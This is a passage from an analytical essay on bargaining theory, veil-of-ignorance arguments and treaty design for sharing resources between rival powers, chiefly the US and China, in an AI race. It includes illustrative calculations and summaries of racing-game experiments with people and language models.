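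A race is simpler, because the rivals can remove the risk entirely by fixing their shares. Only one rival has to be cautious for an agreement to leave a surplus. If only one side in the two-power example had logarithmic value, the two would need about 5,100 of the 10,000 units between them, leaving nearly half as surplus.

If both rivals value resources linearly, neither will accept a smaller expected share in return for a more certain one, but both may gain from an agreement that makes a catastrophe less likely. Bostrom and colleagues point out that racing developers may neglect safety research, be unwilling to wait while they test their controls, and avoid control methods that make their systems perform worse.

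The 75% risk in Gan's main scenario would make almost any reasonable split attractive, but a much smaller risk is enough. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone, and a deal cuts this to 5%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. At even odds, the race gives each side 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the resources on average. A promised share s is worth 0.95 × s, so a party with linear value will accept any share above

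0.40 / 0.95 = 42%

Together, the two parties need 84%, which leaves a surplus of about 16%. The table gives the same calculation for other risks, which are also hypothetical.

| Risk if they race | Risk with a deal | Each side needs at even odds | Surplus | Even split suits both if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 26% | 47% | 5% and 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 42% | 16% | 41% and 59% |
| 20% | 15% | 47% | 6% | 47% and 53% |
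| 10% | 5% | 47% | 5% | 47% and 53% |

A deal that reduces the danger only slightly therefore works only for rivals who are almost evenly matched, unless they can agree on an unequal split.

An altruist may accept much less than 42%. Suppose a linear altruist thinks that resources would do half as much good in the rival's hands as in its own. With even odds of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe, the race is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 60% of the best outcome. A deal with a 5% risk is worth more than that if the altruist's share exceeds about 26%. The less an altruist minds the rival winning, the more it cares about avoiding catastrophe relative to its own share.

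### Experiments with racing games

Two studies from 2026 examined how players behave in a simplified AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

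A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The risk rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%.

Before the race, each person also chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units of play money to a coin flip between 2 and 70. That choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe. The strongest predictor was the opponent's last move. Players were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had.

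The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05), and not significant when the analysis left that move out (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the effect.

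Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, at 17% of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, at 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. In separate races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in any position.

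Instructions affected the models' choices far more than position did. When the prompt described the company's executive as a bold risk-taker rather than as very cautious, the Unsafe rate rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. With the bolder descriptions, GPT-5-nano also took more risks when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because Unsafe moves put a player in the lead, not because leading makes a model take more risks.

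It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Neither study let players agree to share the prize, so neither tests whether anyone would accept a share. A £2 prize is also far too small to show how the value of resources levels off at the scale of a galaxy. Losers kept what they had earned in earlier rounds. Setbacks affected only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin both sides. The players had two minutes per move and could not communicate, while governments can take months to decide, consult experts and negotiate with each other.

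The human results give one reason for doubt about states. People's caution in a private gamble did not carry over to the race, where they reacted mainly to their opponent's last move. If governments behave similarly, even one whose value is strongly concave in resources might start racing once its rival does.

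## What agreement behind a veil of ignorance justifies

An agreement can benefit both rivals and still be unfair to one of them, or to people who never signed it. But early deals may be fairer than late ones. According to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, terms settled while nobody knows who will win tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. The full paper compares such deals to choices behind a *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing which position they will occupy. Because they could end up in any position, they have a selfish reason to care about everyone.

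There are several versions of this thought experiment, and they lead to different conclusions about how to divide things.

### Three versions of the veil

*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces one version of the veil of ignorance to a few lines in a 1953 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) gives the example of a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because he would be at best a minor official under socialism. This is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he would have to compare the two systems as if he had an equal chance of being any member of society.

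If the society has n members and u₁ to uₙ are their utilities, he has a 1/n chance of receiving each one. His expected utility is therefore

(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

This is society's average utility, so someone who maximises expected utility will choose the system with the highest average. He has to imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. For example, he should judge a student dormitory's plan to serve a lot of fish by whether the students like fish.

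In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls also withholds the probabilities. The parties do not know their wealth, talents or values, and have no basis for estimating how likely they are to occupy any position. None of them can reasonably expect more than an equal share, and none has a reason to accept less, so they start from equality. They then allow inequalities that leave everyone better off than equality would. This leads to the *difference principle*, under which economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Basic liberties take priority over this principle, so nobody may trade them for wealth.

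Rawls compares this reasoning to the maximin rule, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, but he does not recommend it for ordinary decisions. The rule becomes plausible when people can't estimate the odds, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and would find the worst results of the other options intolerable.

Harsanyi agrees that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only where it gives nearly the same result as maximising expected utility. Where the two rules clearly differ, he thinks maximin gives the wrong answer. He imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin rules out Chicago however small the risk. Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can bet on a candidate winning or losing an election, and either bet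 pays $100 if you are right. If you bet on a win, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. In the same way, someone who follows maximin is acting as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

The flight is a weak counterexample to Rawls, because travellers know that crashes are rare and care a lot about the better job. Choosing principles for a whole society is much closer to the conditions he describes. The argument about bets applies more widely, but it shows only that a choice can be described with probabilities, not which probabilities a person with no evidence should use.

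In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe real people who know who they are and choose rules for a long series of later decisions. They cannot foresee which of those decisions they will win, so each expects to win some and lose others. Self-interest then leads them to choose rules that work well for the average member of the group, just as card players can agree on fair rules before anyone has seen a hand. Buchanan later called this a *veil of uncertainty*.

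These people choose how many of them must agree before the group can act. Requiring more people to agree makes each member safer from decisions that harm them, but agreement takes longer and anyone whose consent is essential can hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to accept less demanding rules for ordinary public services and to insist on near-unanimity where the group could take away their property.

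### One division, different answers

In the two-power example, all three approaches favour an even split over the race if sharing doesn't reduce the total value. Their recommendations differ when equality reduces it a lot.

Suppose the winner would be so tempted to break an even split that monitoring and enforcement use up 6,000 of the 10,000 units, leaving 2,000 for each side. Under a more modest rule, the winner gives up only a tenth of its winnings, and enforcement uses none of the units. The enforcement figures are invented to show how the theories differ. Utility is logarithmic, as before.

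| Rule | Winner gets | Loser gets | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10,000 units | 1 unit | 2.00 |
| Winner gives up a tenth | 9,000 units | 1,000 units | 3.48 |
| Even split with costly enforcement | 2,000 units | 2,000 units | 3.30 |

Someone reasoning like Harsanyi, with an equal chance of winning or losing, would choose to have the winner give up a tenth. That prospect is as good as a guaranteed 3,000 units, while the even split guarantees only 2,000. The difference principle favours the even split because it gives the loser twice as much.

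Harsanyi's answer also depends on how quickly value levels off. If value were linear, the race and the one-tenth rule would be almost equally good, averaging about 5,000 units each, and the even split would be much worse. The difference principle would still favour the even split.

Rawls's reasons for caution are good reasons to avoid the race, but weak reasons to prefer 2,000 units to 1,000 when choosing between the two deals. The loser of the race keeps only a tenth of what it has today, which its people might find intolerable. Under either deal, it ends up at least a hundred times richer than today.

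Rawls concedes that it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain to the better off to depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answers in part that he did not intend the difference principle for such abstract cases. He also designed it for the basic institutions of a single society, so applying it to rival states requires a further argument.

The answer Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning gives depends on how many contests the rivals expect. Suppose they expect a hundred contests like this one, with each side having an independent and even chance of winning each time. Each side will end up with about 500,000 units whether the winner takes everything or always gives up a tenth, because wins and losses will mostly cancel out. If they spend resources enforcing an even split every time, each will have only 200,000.

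Over a long series of contests, even risk-averse rivals have little need to share each prize. But a decisive strategic advantage could let the winner of the first contest win all the later ones. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, an uneven rule is acceptable to both rivals because they take turns winning, which they would no longer do.

The answer also changes if the positions behind the veil belong to people instead of governments. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an even split between the countries would give each American about four times as much as each Chinese person. Someone with an equal chance of being any citizen of either country would prefer equal shares per person, assuming everyone has the same concave utility. China would then receive about 80% of the total. If each country were equally likely to win the race, the United States would still do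 better with this deal than by racing, but its negotiators would be very unlikely to propose it.

### What racing powers already know

The United States and China are behind only a partial veil of ignorance, because each knows which country it is, what it values and roughly how likely it is to win.

Knowledge of the odds makes a large difference. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, it will demand at least 3,981 of the 10,000 units. Someone who did not know which country they belonged to would still have an even chance of being on the winning side:

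0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

This person would accept 100 units. The American government asks for almost forty times as much because it knows it is the favourite.

Governments also know their own values, whereas Rawls's parties cannot favour their own religion or ideology because they do not know what it is. A government may therefore insist on terms that help to spread its religion or ideology. If it knows that it values its share linearly, it can also refuse any share below the average it expects from the race, even if a more cautious rival would find that share attractive.

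Equal odds of winning would not guarantee fair terms. In the two-power example, each side will accept any share above 1%, so a treaty that gave the United States 95% and China 5% would still benefit both. Uncertainty about who will win does not affect which country gets the larger share, because the treaty assigns the shares to named countries.

The treaty could instead specify shares for the winner and the loser. Suppose the winner keeps a fraction w of the total, and a government with logarithmic value has a chance p of winning. The best rule for that government maximises

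p × log(w) + (1 − p) × log(1 − w)

Each government does best when the winner's share, w, equals its own chance of winning, p. At even odds, both governments want the winner to keep half, so they have nothing to bargain over. But if the United States has a 90% chance of winning, it would like the winner to keep 90%, while China would like the winner to keep only 10%. Terms that refer to winners and losers therefore lead self-interested governments to choose impartially only when the odds are close to even.

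Buchanan and Tullock recognise a similar limit, saying that their theory has "little relevance" for a society divided into lasting groups, one of which already has a clear advantage. To profit from a biased rule, people would have to foresee the issues that will arise, predict how the rule will settle them, expect to gain more than they lose, and persuade everyone else to accept it. Buchanan and Tullock rely on this last condition to block special privileges, but in an AI race a weak rival might accept a biased rule because racing would be even worse.

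The parties still gain from an agreement behind the partial veil, since mutual gain requires only concave value and an uncertain winner. The case for equal terms, or for terms that maximise average welfare, is weaker. Forethought suggests that agreements will come closer to maximising welfare as ignorance becomes more symmetric, but calls the analogy imperfect. The form of the agreement also matters, as the 95–5 treaty shows. A treaty that gives fixed shares to the winner and the loser, signed while the odds are near even, has a much better claim to fairness than one that gives fixed shares to named countries.

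### Whether a deal that everyone prefers is good

A deal might be good simply because everyone wants it, whether or not it is fair. Forethought argues that we have a generally compelling reason to favour an arrangement if it improves the prospects of everyone involved, by their own judgement, and makes nobody else worse off. This principle of *ex ante unanimity* is appealing because anyone who rejects such a deal has to defend an alternative that every party considers worse.

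But people can also unanimously prefer a gamble. Suppose two people, for whom each additional unit is worth the same, own 40 units each and can exchange them for a coin toss that gives one of them 100 and the other nothing. The toss is worth 50 units to each on average, so both prefer it, although it is certain to leave one of them destitute. If two governments care so much about dominance that both would rather race than share, racing is the better option by this principle. The principle supports sharing only for parties who dislike the gamble.

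Whether that is a flaw depends on what we think matters. Harsanyi could approve of the coin toss, because it raises average utility from 40 to 50. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would object, because everyone knows beforehand that one person will end up with nothing. Neither party can complain that the toss was unfair, but the loser may still go hungry.

Unanimity can also rest on mistakes. Suppose two governments with linear value each believe they have an 80% chance of winning. Each expects 8,000 units on average from the race, so each prefers it to an even split of 5,000. Their probabilities add up to 160%, so at least one government is wrong. An outsider who sees this has little reason to defer to their agreement, because they agree to race but disagree about who will win.

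The power-sharing proposal avoids this problem, since it assumes that both sides agree on the odds. But both might still make other mistakes, such as trusting an enforcement system that doesn't work or greatly underestimating what future resources can do. Forethought describes someone who gives up a claim because they see no use for so much wealth, and later discovers many uses for it. That person made a mistake ex ante, unlike a family that bought fire insurance and never needed it.

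#### People who did not sign

The condition that nobody else becomes worse off is easy to overlook. Suppose that in a race, both powers need other countries' factories and military bases, and each promises those countries 2,000 of the 10,000 units if it wins, which would leave the winner with 8,000. If the powers instead agree to split everything evenly, they no longer need help and can withdraw their promises. At even odds, each power exchanges a gamble worth about 89 units for a certain 5,000. Both powers gain, but the other countries lose the 2,000 units they were promised. Companies similarly gain at their customers' expense when they stop competing and raise their prices.

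About four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone alive would therefore probably reject a treaty that left nothing for other countries. Still, those countries might prefer two dominant powers to one. Forethought argues that even two systems would allow comparison and healthy competition, while a single autocrat could impose one set of values on everyone and give them no way to leave.

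Some countries are strong enough to demand a say in the agreement. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for computer chips. New chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in a period of very fast AI progress. Most countries have no comparable bargaining power. Giving every country a veto would protect the weaker ones, but by Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning it would also encourage each country to hold out for more, which might prevent any agreement.

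The signatories could more easily set aside a share for everyone else. In the two-power example at even odds, they could give half of all resources to people who did not sign and still have 2,500 units each, 25 times what each needs to prefer the deal. Forethought mentions that part of the surplus could go to "moral public goods". But the argument from risk aversion gives the signatories no reason to share with anyone else.

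Future people cannot bargain, even in principle. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A permanent division of the stars would bind far more people than any constitution has. It might also affect how many people will ever live. That would make Harsanyi's method hard to apply, because the method assumes an equal chance of being each of n people, and the choice would change n.

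AI systems may be another absent party. MacAskill leaves open whether they have moral status, that is, whether their interests count for their own sake. He lists their rights among the questions we are not yet wise enough to settle. If some AI systems do have moral status, a treaty that divides computers between two governments could also share out the minds running on them as property.

#### Rational consent to unjust terms

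People can rationally agree to terrible terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* discusses an example from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who imagined people agreeing to form a state. Locke's parties begin with equal political rights but know their sex, race and wealth. Women, racial minorities and men without enough property could rationally give up their political rights to gain the benefits of an organised society. A small class of wealthy white men would then rule everyone else. Rawls's veil prevents such a bargain by hiding the facts about themselves that lead people to accept it.

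An AI race could create the same pressure. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, China would do better by accepting little more than one ten-thousandth of future resources than by racing. China's consent would show that the race was terrible for it, but would not make that share just. A government's consent is also weaker evidence than its people's, especially if the agreement secures a dictator's rule over them.

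Some critics of Rawls object that hypothetical agreements cannot bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his thought experiment is meant to reveal what justice already requires, so it does not need to create new obligations. Governments that sign a treaty do have an obligation to one another because they actually promised, but they may have promised under pressure that Rawls's veil would have removed. Defenders of an early agreement therefore need to show separately that the parties consented and that the terms are fair.

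### Deciding now or waiting

Many of these problems might become easier with time, because people could learn what future resources are good for, whether AI systems have interests and which forms of government last. In Forethought's 2025 essay, MacAskill recommends delaying settlement beyond Earth and large-scale extraction of resources from space. These limits could take effect only if very fast AI progress begins, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new law might also make any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement.

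MacAskill would also give important new laws and institutions an expiry date, after which they would need fresh approval. The period could be 20 years, or the time it takes to perform a certain amount of computation, in case AI makes a calendar year far more eventful. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project.

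But waiting rules out deals that depend on not knowing who will win. An expiry date can undermine them too, according to Forethought's 2026 paper. If one power is much stronger when a 20-year agreement ends, it can demand new terms that reflect its strength. Both sides may foresee this and spend the 20 years racing to be the stronger one.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. MacAskill himself suggests that the United States could promise to share power and benefits. A treaty could fix each side's share now, temporarily ban both from settling other star systems, and leave open how anyone may use the resources. That would keep the insurance and postpone the decisions that need the most reflection. The ban would need enforcement, though, because whoever broke it first could gain a lasting advantage.

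Risk-averse rivals benefit from not knowing who will win, but they gain nothing from not knowing what the resources are worth or whether enforcement will work. The best time to sign would therefore be after they have learned these things but before anyone pulls ahead. That time may never come, because the same AI progress that improves the advice they get could also reveal the winner.

#### The warning from Russia

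Early trades can turn out very badly, as they did in Russia in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen an equal voucher representing a share of national wealth. According to Forethought, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. Much of the country's wealth ended up with a few insiders.

Each sale could satisfy the principle of ex ante unanimity, since the seller needed money for food, the buyer wanted the voucher, and both preferred to trade. But the equal starting point did not protect the sellers, who had little idea what they were giving up and whose poverty made it hard to wait. The loans-for-shares auctions of 1995 also contributed to the concentration. The government used them to transfer stakes in some of the largest companies to well-connected bankers, which no restriction on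 selling vouchers would have prevented.

The case applies most directly if governments give citizens tradable claims to stars. People who lost their jobs to AI might sell those claims to pay the rent, and could not earn them back by working. Governments are less likely to sell for lack of cash or out of simple ignorance. But a government that feared defeat might also accept a bad deal in exchange for security, and its rival might know more about what that government was giving up.

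#### Testing the guardrails

Forethought proposes several protections, mainly for deals between individuals, and admits that none is completely reliable. One is to let people make a deal only if they can show that they understand it. Such a test might have stopped some Russians from selling their vouchers for almost nothing. It would also have kept the poorest from raising money when they most needed it, and whoever wrote the test would have had great power over other people's property. Nobody has the authority to set such a test for governments. The closest substitute might be to require public debate and, where there is a legislature, its approval.

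Another protection is to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or by mistake, though poor judgement alone is usually not enough. Forethought suggests that wider grounds for release may become workable as AI helps judges assess what the parties could have known. The parties could also agree in advance that a particular future AI model will decide whether their deal was misconceived.

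This protection is much riskier for a power-sharing treaty, because the winner will have a strong incentive to argue that the treaty was a mistake and may control the AI model that judges the argument. A safer clause would let either side request a review but require both to agree before the treaty ends. The winner could not then leave on its own, though the same rule would bind a loser who had given up too much. Any power that wants protection from its own mistakes has to accept some risk that the other side will exploit that protection.

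A cap on how much anyone can commit is simpler, and nobody has to judge whether people are wise. For example, Forethought suggests letting individuals stake no more than 10% of their eventual claim to future resources. Under such a rule, a Russian family would have kept at least nine tenths of its voucher.

The same cap could work well between great powers if value flattens quickly. Suppose value is logarithmic, the winner in the two-power example can give up at most a tenth of its 10,000 units, and enforcement costs nothing. At even odds, average utility rises from 2 in the race to 3.48, compared with 3.70 under an even split. The capped deal provides 87% of the gain from an even split because the first 1,000 units matter far more to the loser than the next 4,000. Both sides would prefer the capped deal to the race unless one of them had more than about a 98% chance of winning. With square-root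 value, the deal still provides 63% of the gain at even odds.

A cap also limits the damage if the powers have misjudged what they are sharing. But it gives the loser much less control. A tenth of all resources would make the loser very rich by today's standards, though perhaps not strong enough to defend itself against a rival with nine times as much.

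## How the odds, the timing and disagreement set the terms

At even odds, both powers in the two-power example gain from any split between 1–99 and 99–1. The split they agree on depends partly on the *disagreement point*, which is what each side expects if the talks fail (here, the race). A side that expects to do well in the race can more easily walk away from the talks, so its odds of winning affect its share even if nobody races in the end.

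### What two equally skilled bargainers would agree on

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out what deal he thought two highly rational people would reach if they bargained equally well and knew each other's preferences. He required that no other possible deal be better for both of them, and that they gain equally if their positions are the same. Ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change the outcome, and neither should the units used to measure each person's utility, because those units are arbitrary.

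Only one rule meets all these conditions. The two choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over the disagreement point:

(first side's utility from the deal − its utility without one) × (second side's utility from the deal − its utility without one)

The proof relies on the freedom to choose units of utility. We can choose them so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No possible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the first one could give a product above 1. The possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no deal has gains adding up to more than 2. In that set, a gain of 1 each is the only deal that treats both people alike and leaves no room for improvement. Removing the extra deals doesn't change the solution, so a gain of 1 each also solves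 the original problem. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived a solution both from conditions like these and from a model of the negotiation itself.

In the two-power example, let p be the probability that the United States wins and x the number of units it gets from the deal. The two sides choose x to maximise

(log₁₀(x) − 4p) × (log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p))

At even odds, the best x is 5,000. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, racing has a utility of 3.2 for the United States and 0.8 for China. The product is then largest when the United States gets about 7,850 units, a split of roughly 78 to 22. Compared with an even split, this makes the United States' gain over racing 39% larger and China's 13% smaller.

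Negotiators might prefer a simpler rule. They could ignore the odds and split everything equally, or they could give each side its certainty equivalent and then split the surplus equally. Under the second rule, if the United States has an 80% chance of winning, the certainty equivalents are 1,585 units for the United States and 6 for the other side, and half the surplus is 4,204. The United States would get 58% of the total.

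| Chance that the US wins | US share, equal split | US share, surplus split equally | US share, Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 51% | 59% |
| 80% | 50% | 58% | 78% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 99% | US refuses | 96% | 98% |

With logarithmic value, Nash's solution gives each side a share close to its chance of winning. If the United States raises its chance from 50% to 60% before the talks, its share rises by nine percentage points under Nash's solution, but by only one if the sides split the surplus equally. Governments that expect to bargain as Nash describes therefore have good reason to race until talks begin. A commitment to equal shares would remove that reason, but a strong favourite would not accept it.

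Nash shows that two people who value money linearly and can pay each other end up with the same profit, so his solution for two sides with linear value is to split the surplus equally. A deal between such rivals creates a surplus only if the race destroys something. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that a deal cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, but that the United States has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The United States then needs at least 67% of the resources to accept the deal, and China needs at least 17%. Sharing the remaining 16% equally gives the United States about 75% and China about 25%.

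Fear of losing also weakens a bargainer. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and tougher demands make a breakdown in talks more likely. The more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. The effect can be large under Nash's solution too. If the odds are even but the United States values its share linearly while China values its share logarithmically, the United States gets about 86%. Each government therefore has a reason to appear less afraid of losing than it is, which makes Nash's assumption that they know each other's preferences hard to defend.

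### Why the surplus shrinks with waiting

Forethought argues that both sides should prefer to sign as early as possible, whoever is ahead, even though each may want to wait for better odds if the odds affect the terms.

Suppose both sides put the American chance of winning the AI race at 80% today. They can't expect to put it at 85% next month, because whatever leads them to expect this is already a reason to say 85% now. News may move their estimate in either direction, but the average of the possible new estimates must be 80%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

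Next comes the shape of the surplus, which is 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)). Its second derivative with respect to p is

−16 × (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p)))

This is negative for every p, so the surplus is concave in the odds. By Jensen's inequality, its average over several possible values of p is lower than its value at the average p. That average is today's p, so the expected surplus tomorrow is lower than the surplus today.

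For example, suppose news will move the American chance of winning from 80% to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus, now about 8,410 units, would rise to 9,350 at 70% but fall to 6,020 at 90%. The average is about 7,680, so both sides should expect the surplus to shrink, although there is an even chance that it will grow.

The same reasoning applies to any concave value. Each further point of utility takes more units than the last, so an actor's certainty equivalent rises faster and faster as its chance of winning improves. If both sides have linear value, their certainty equivalents rise at a constant rate and the surplus is the same at all odds. They then lose nothing when the odds shift, though a dangerous race may still harm them if it continues while they talk.

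### Who gains by holding out

After the news arrives, the two powers can still sign a treaty and divide all 10,000 units, so a smaller surplus does not mean that resources have disappeared. By waiting, they lose certainty about the terms, and one side may bear most of that loss.

Forethought finds that the favourite gains by waiting to sign and the weaker side loses, even though news could improve the weaker side's odds. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and it and China will split the surplus equally whenever they sign. If they sign today, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait for news that moves the American chance to 70% or 90%, the United States will get 5,308 units at 70% or 6,989 at 90%, a prospect it values as much as a certain 6,091. China will get 4,692 or 3,011, which it values as much as a certain 3,759. By waiting, the United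 States therefore gains about 300 units and China loses about 450.

China can solve the problem by offering the United States an extra 375 units to sign today. The United States then gets 6,164 and China keeps 3,836, and both prefer this to waiting. Forethought cites the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain without transaction costs will reach an agreement that makes their joint gain as large as possible. But real governments bargain slowly and have to defend the result at home. Chinese leaders might find it very hard to explain giving up future resources just to sign a few months sooner.

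The payment may not be necessary. If the powers use Nash's solution instead, the United States would get about 7,850 units by agreeing today, while waiting would be worth about 7,800 to it. China would get 2,150 today, while waiting would be worth 1,900. Both would lose by waiting, though the United States would lose very little. Whether a power gains by holding out depends on how the parties expect to bargain later, as well as on who is ahead.

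### What early information destroys

Delay hurts the parties most if they wait until they know who will win. At even odds, an early agreement could have given each 5,000 units for certain. Without one, each faces a race that it values at 100 units, so getting better information before agreeing makes both worse off ex ante.

Economists call this loss the *Hirshleifer effect*. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines a community of identical people who can trade corn but cannot store it or grow more. Each has 100 units this year. Next year, there is a 60% chance that each will have 200 units and a 40% chance that each will have 80. A perfect public forecast of next year's supply would be worth nothing to the community, because everyone would still eat the same amount of corn.

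Someone who alone knew that next year would be good could sell their claims that pay corn only in a bad year, which they knew to be worthless, and buy claims to 133 more units in the good year. Hirshleifer concludes that people have too strong an incentive to spend resources on private forecasts.

Everyone in this community has the same luck, so there is nothing to insure. Public information becomes harmful when some people will win and others lose. *Risk sharing with private and public information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) describes the conventional view, which goes back to Hirshleifer, that better information about people's future incomes removes their opportunities to insure each other.

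Secret information could stop rivals from signing even when the public odds look equal. A government would refuse to share if it privately learned it was about to win, and would be eager to share if it learned it was about to lose. A government that unexpectedly received an offer of half the future might therefore be more encouraged than alarmed, since the offer would suggest that the other side was in trouble. If both governments reason this way, neither may want to make the first offer.

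Information can still be useful when people can act on it. In a second version of his example, Hirshleifer lets each person give up one unit of corn now to have 2.5 more units next year, but each must choose beforehand whether to invest for a good year or a bad one. A public forecast then helps the whole community, because everyone can invest for the kind of year that is coming. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a related trade-off, in which public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but weakens the market in which they could insure each other.

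### The case for waiting

Some of what rivals could learn by waiting would help them write a better treaty. Forethought admits that monitoring and enforcement methods would be largely untested early in a period of very fast AI progress, and that politicians might find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

A small improvement in enforcement can justify a delay. Suppose a treaty signed today at even odds has only a 50% chance of holding, and both sides return to the race if it fails. For each side, it has an expected utility of

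0.5 × 3.70 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.85

Suppose they wait a year, by which time one of them will be an 80% favourite, but neither knows which. They would then agree on Nash's 78–22 split, which has an average utility of 3.61 across the two positions. The later treaty is as good as the earlier one if it has about a 53% chance of holding, so a year of work on inspections would need to raise that chance by only three percentage points.

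That calculation assumes that nobody wins the race during the year. If there is a one-in-four chance that somebody will, the later treaty needs about a 70% chance of holding. If the chance is one in two, even a perfectly reliable treaty would not make up for the delay. Waiting therefore does little harm while the odds are only fluctuating, but a great deal near the end of the race. This weakens Forethought's case for the earliest possible deal, but it hardly supports waiting, because nobody knows when the race will end.

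The parties could also begin with the checks that already work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed deal between the United States and China, argues that controlling the supply of AI chips would be easy, because few companies design them and few factories can make them. Auditors could make sure that new chips go only to licensed data centres. Finding the chips that already exist would be slightly harder. But the parties would need much more than knowledge of where chips are to enforce a division of the stars.

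Waiting might also give people time to find out what they want. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 did not know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be, so they allowed for a review after 30 years. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. A review clause lets the parties sign before their values are clear. But the leader in an AI race might be able to dictate the outcome of a review, whereas no country was likely to gain control of all Antarctica during those 30 years.

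### When both sides expect to win

So far we have assumed that the two powers agree on the odds. In reality, each may think it is the likely winner. Each power's estimate of its own chances determines what it will accept, and the two estimates can add up to more than 100%.

With logarithmic value, both powers can be very overconfident and still agree to share. If each gives itself an 80% chance of winning, each needs only 1,585 of the 10,000 units to accept a deal. An even split is acceptable to both as long as neither puts its own chance above about 92%. That limit falls to about 70% with square-root value and to 50% with linear value, so with linear value any mutual overconfidence rules out an even split.

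The limit also falls if losing is less terrible. If the loser kept 1,000 units, two powers with logarithmic value would reject an even split once each thought it had more than a 70% chance of winning. An overconfident government might well both overestimate its chances and underestimate how badly defeat would hurt.

Disagreement also changes the argument about timing. Rivals who agree on the odds cannot expect their shared estimate to move in a particular direction. But a government that thinks its rival is too optimistic should expect the rival to become less so as events unfold, and may delay a deal until that happens.

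Yildiz models this kind of delay in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004). In each round, one of two bargainers, chosen at random, makes an offer. Both are optimistic about how often they will be chosen, and both update their beliefs after seeing who is chosen. If their beliefs are so firm that they hardly learn, they agree immediately. If they learn quickly, each waits for the evidence to persuade the other. They settle once learning slows, well before their beliefs converge. The delay can be very long if they are patient, and both can predict its length at the start.

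Stubborn optimists agree sooner. Yildiz explains that if both sides will stay optimistic for a long time, neither can hope to get much from the other soon, so they have little reason to wait.

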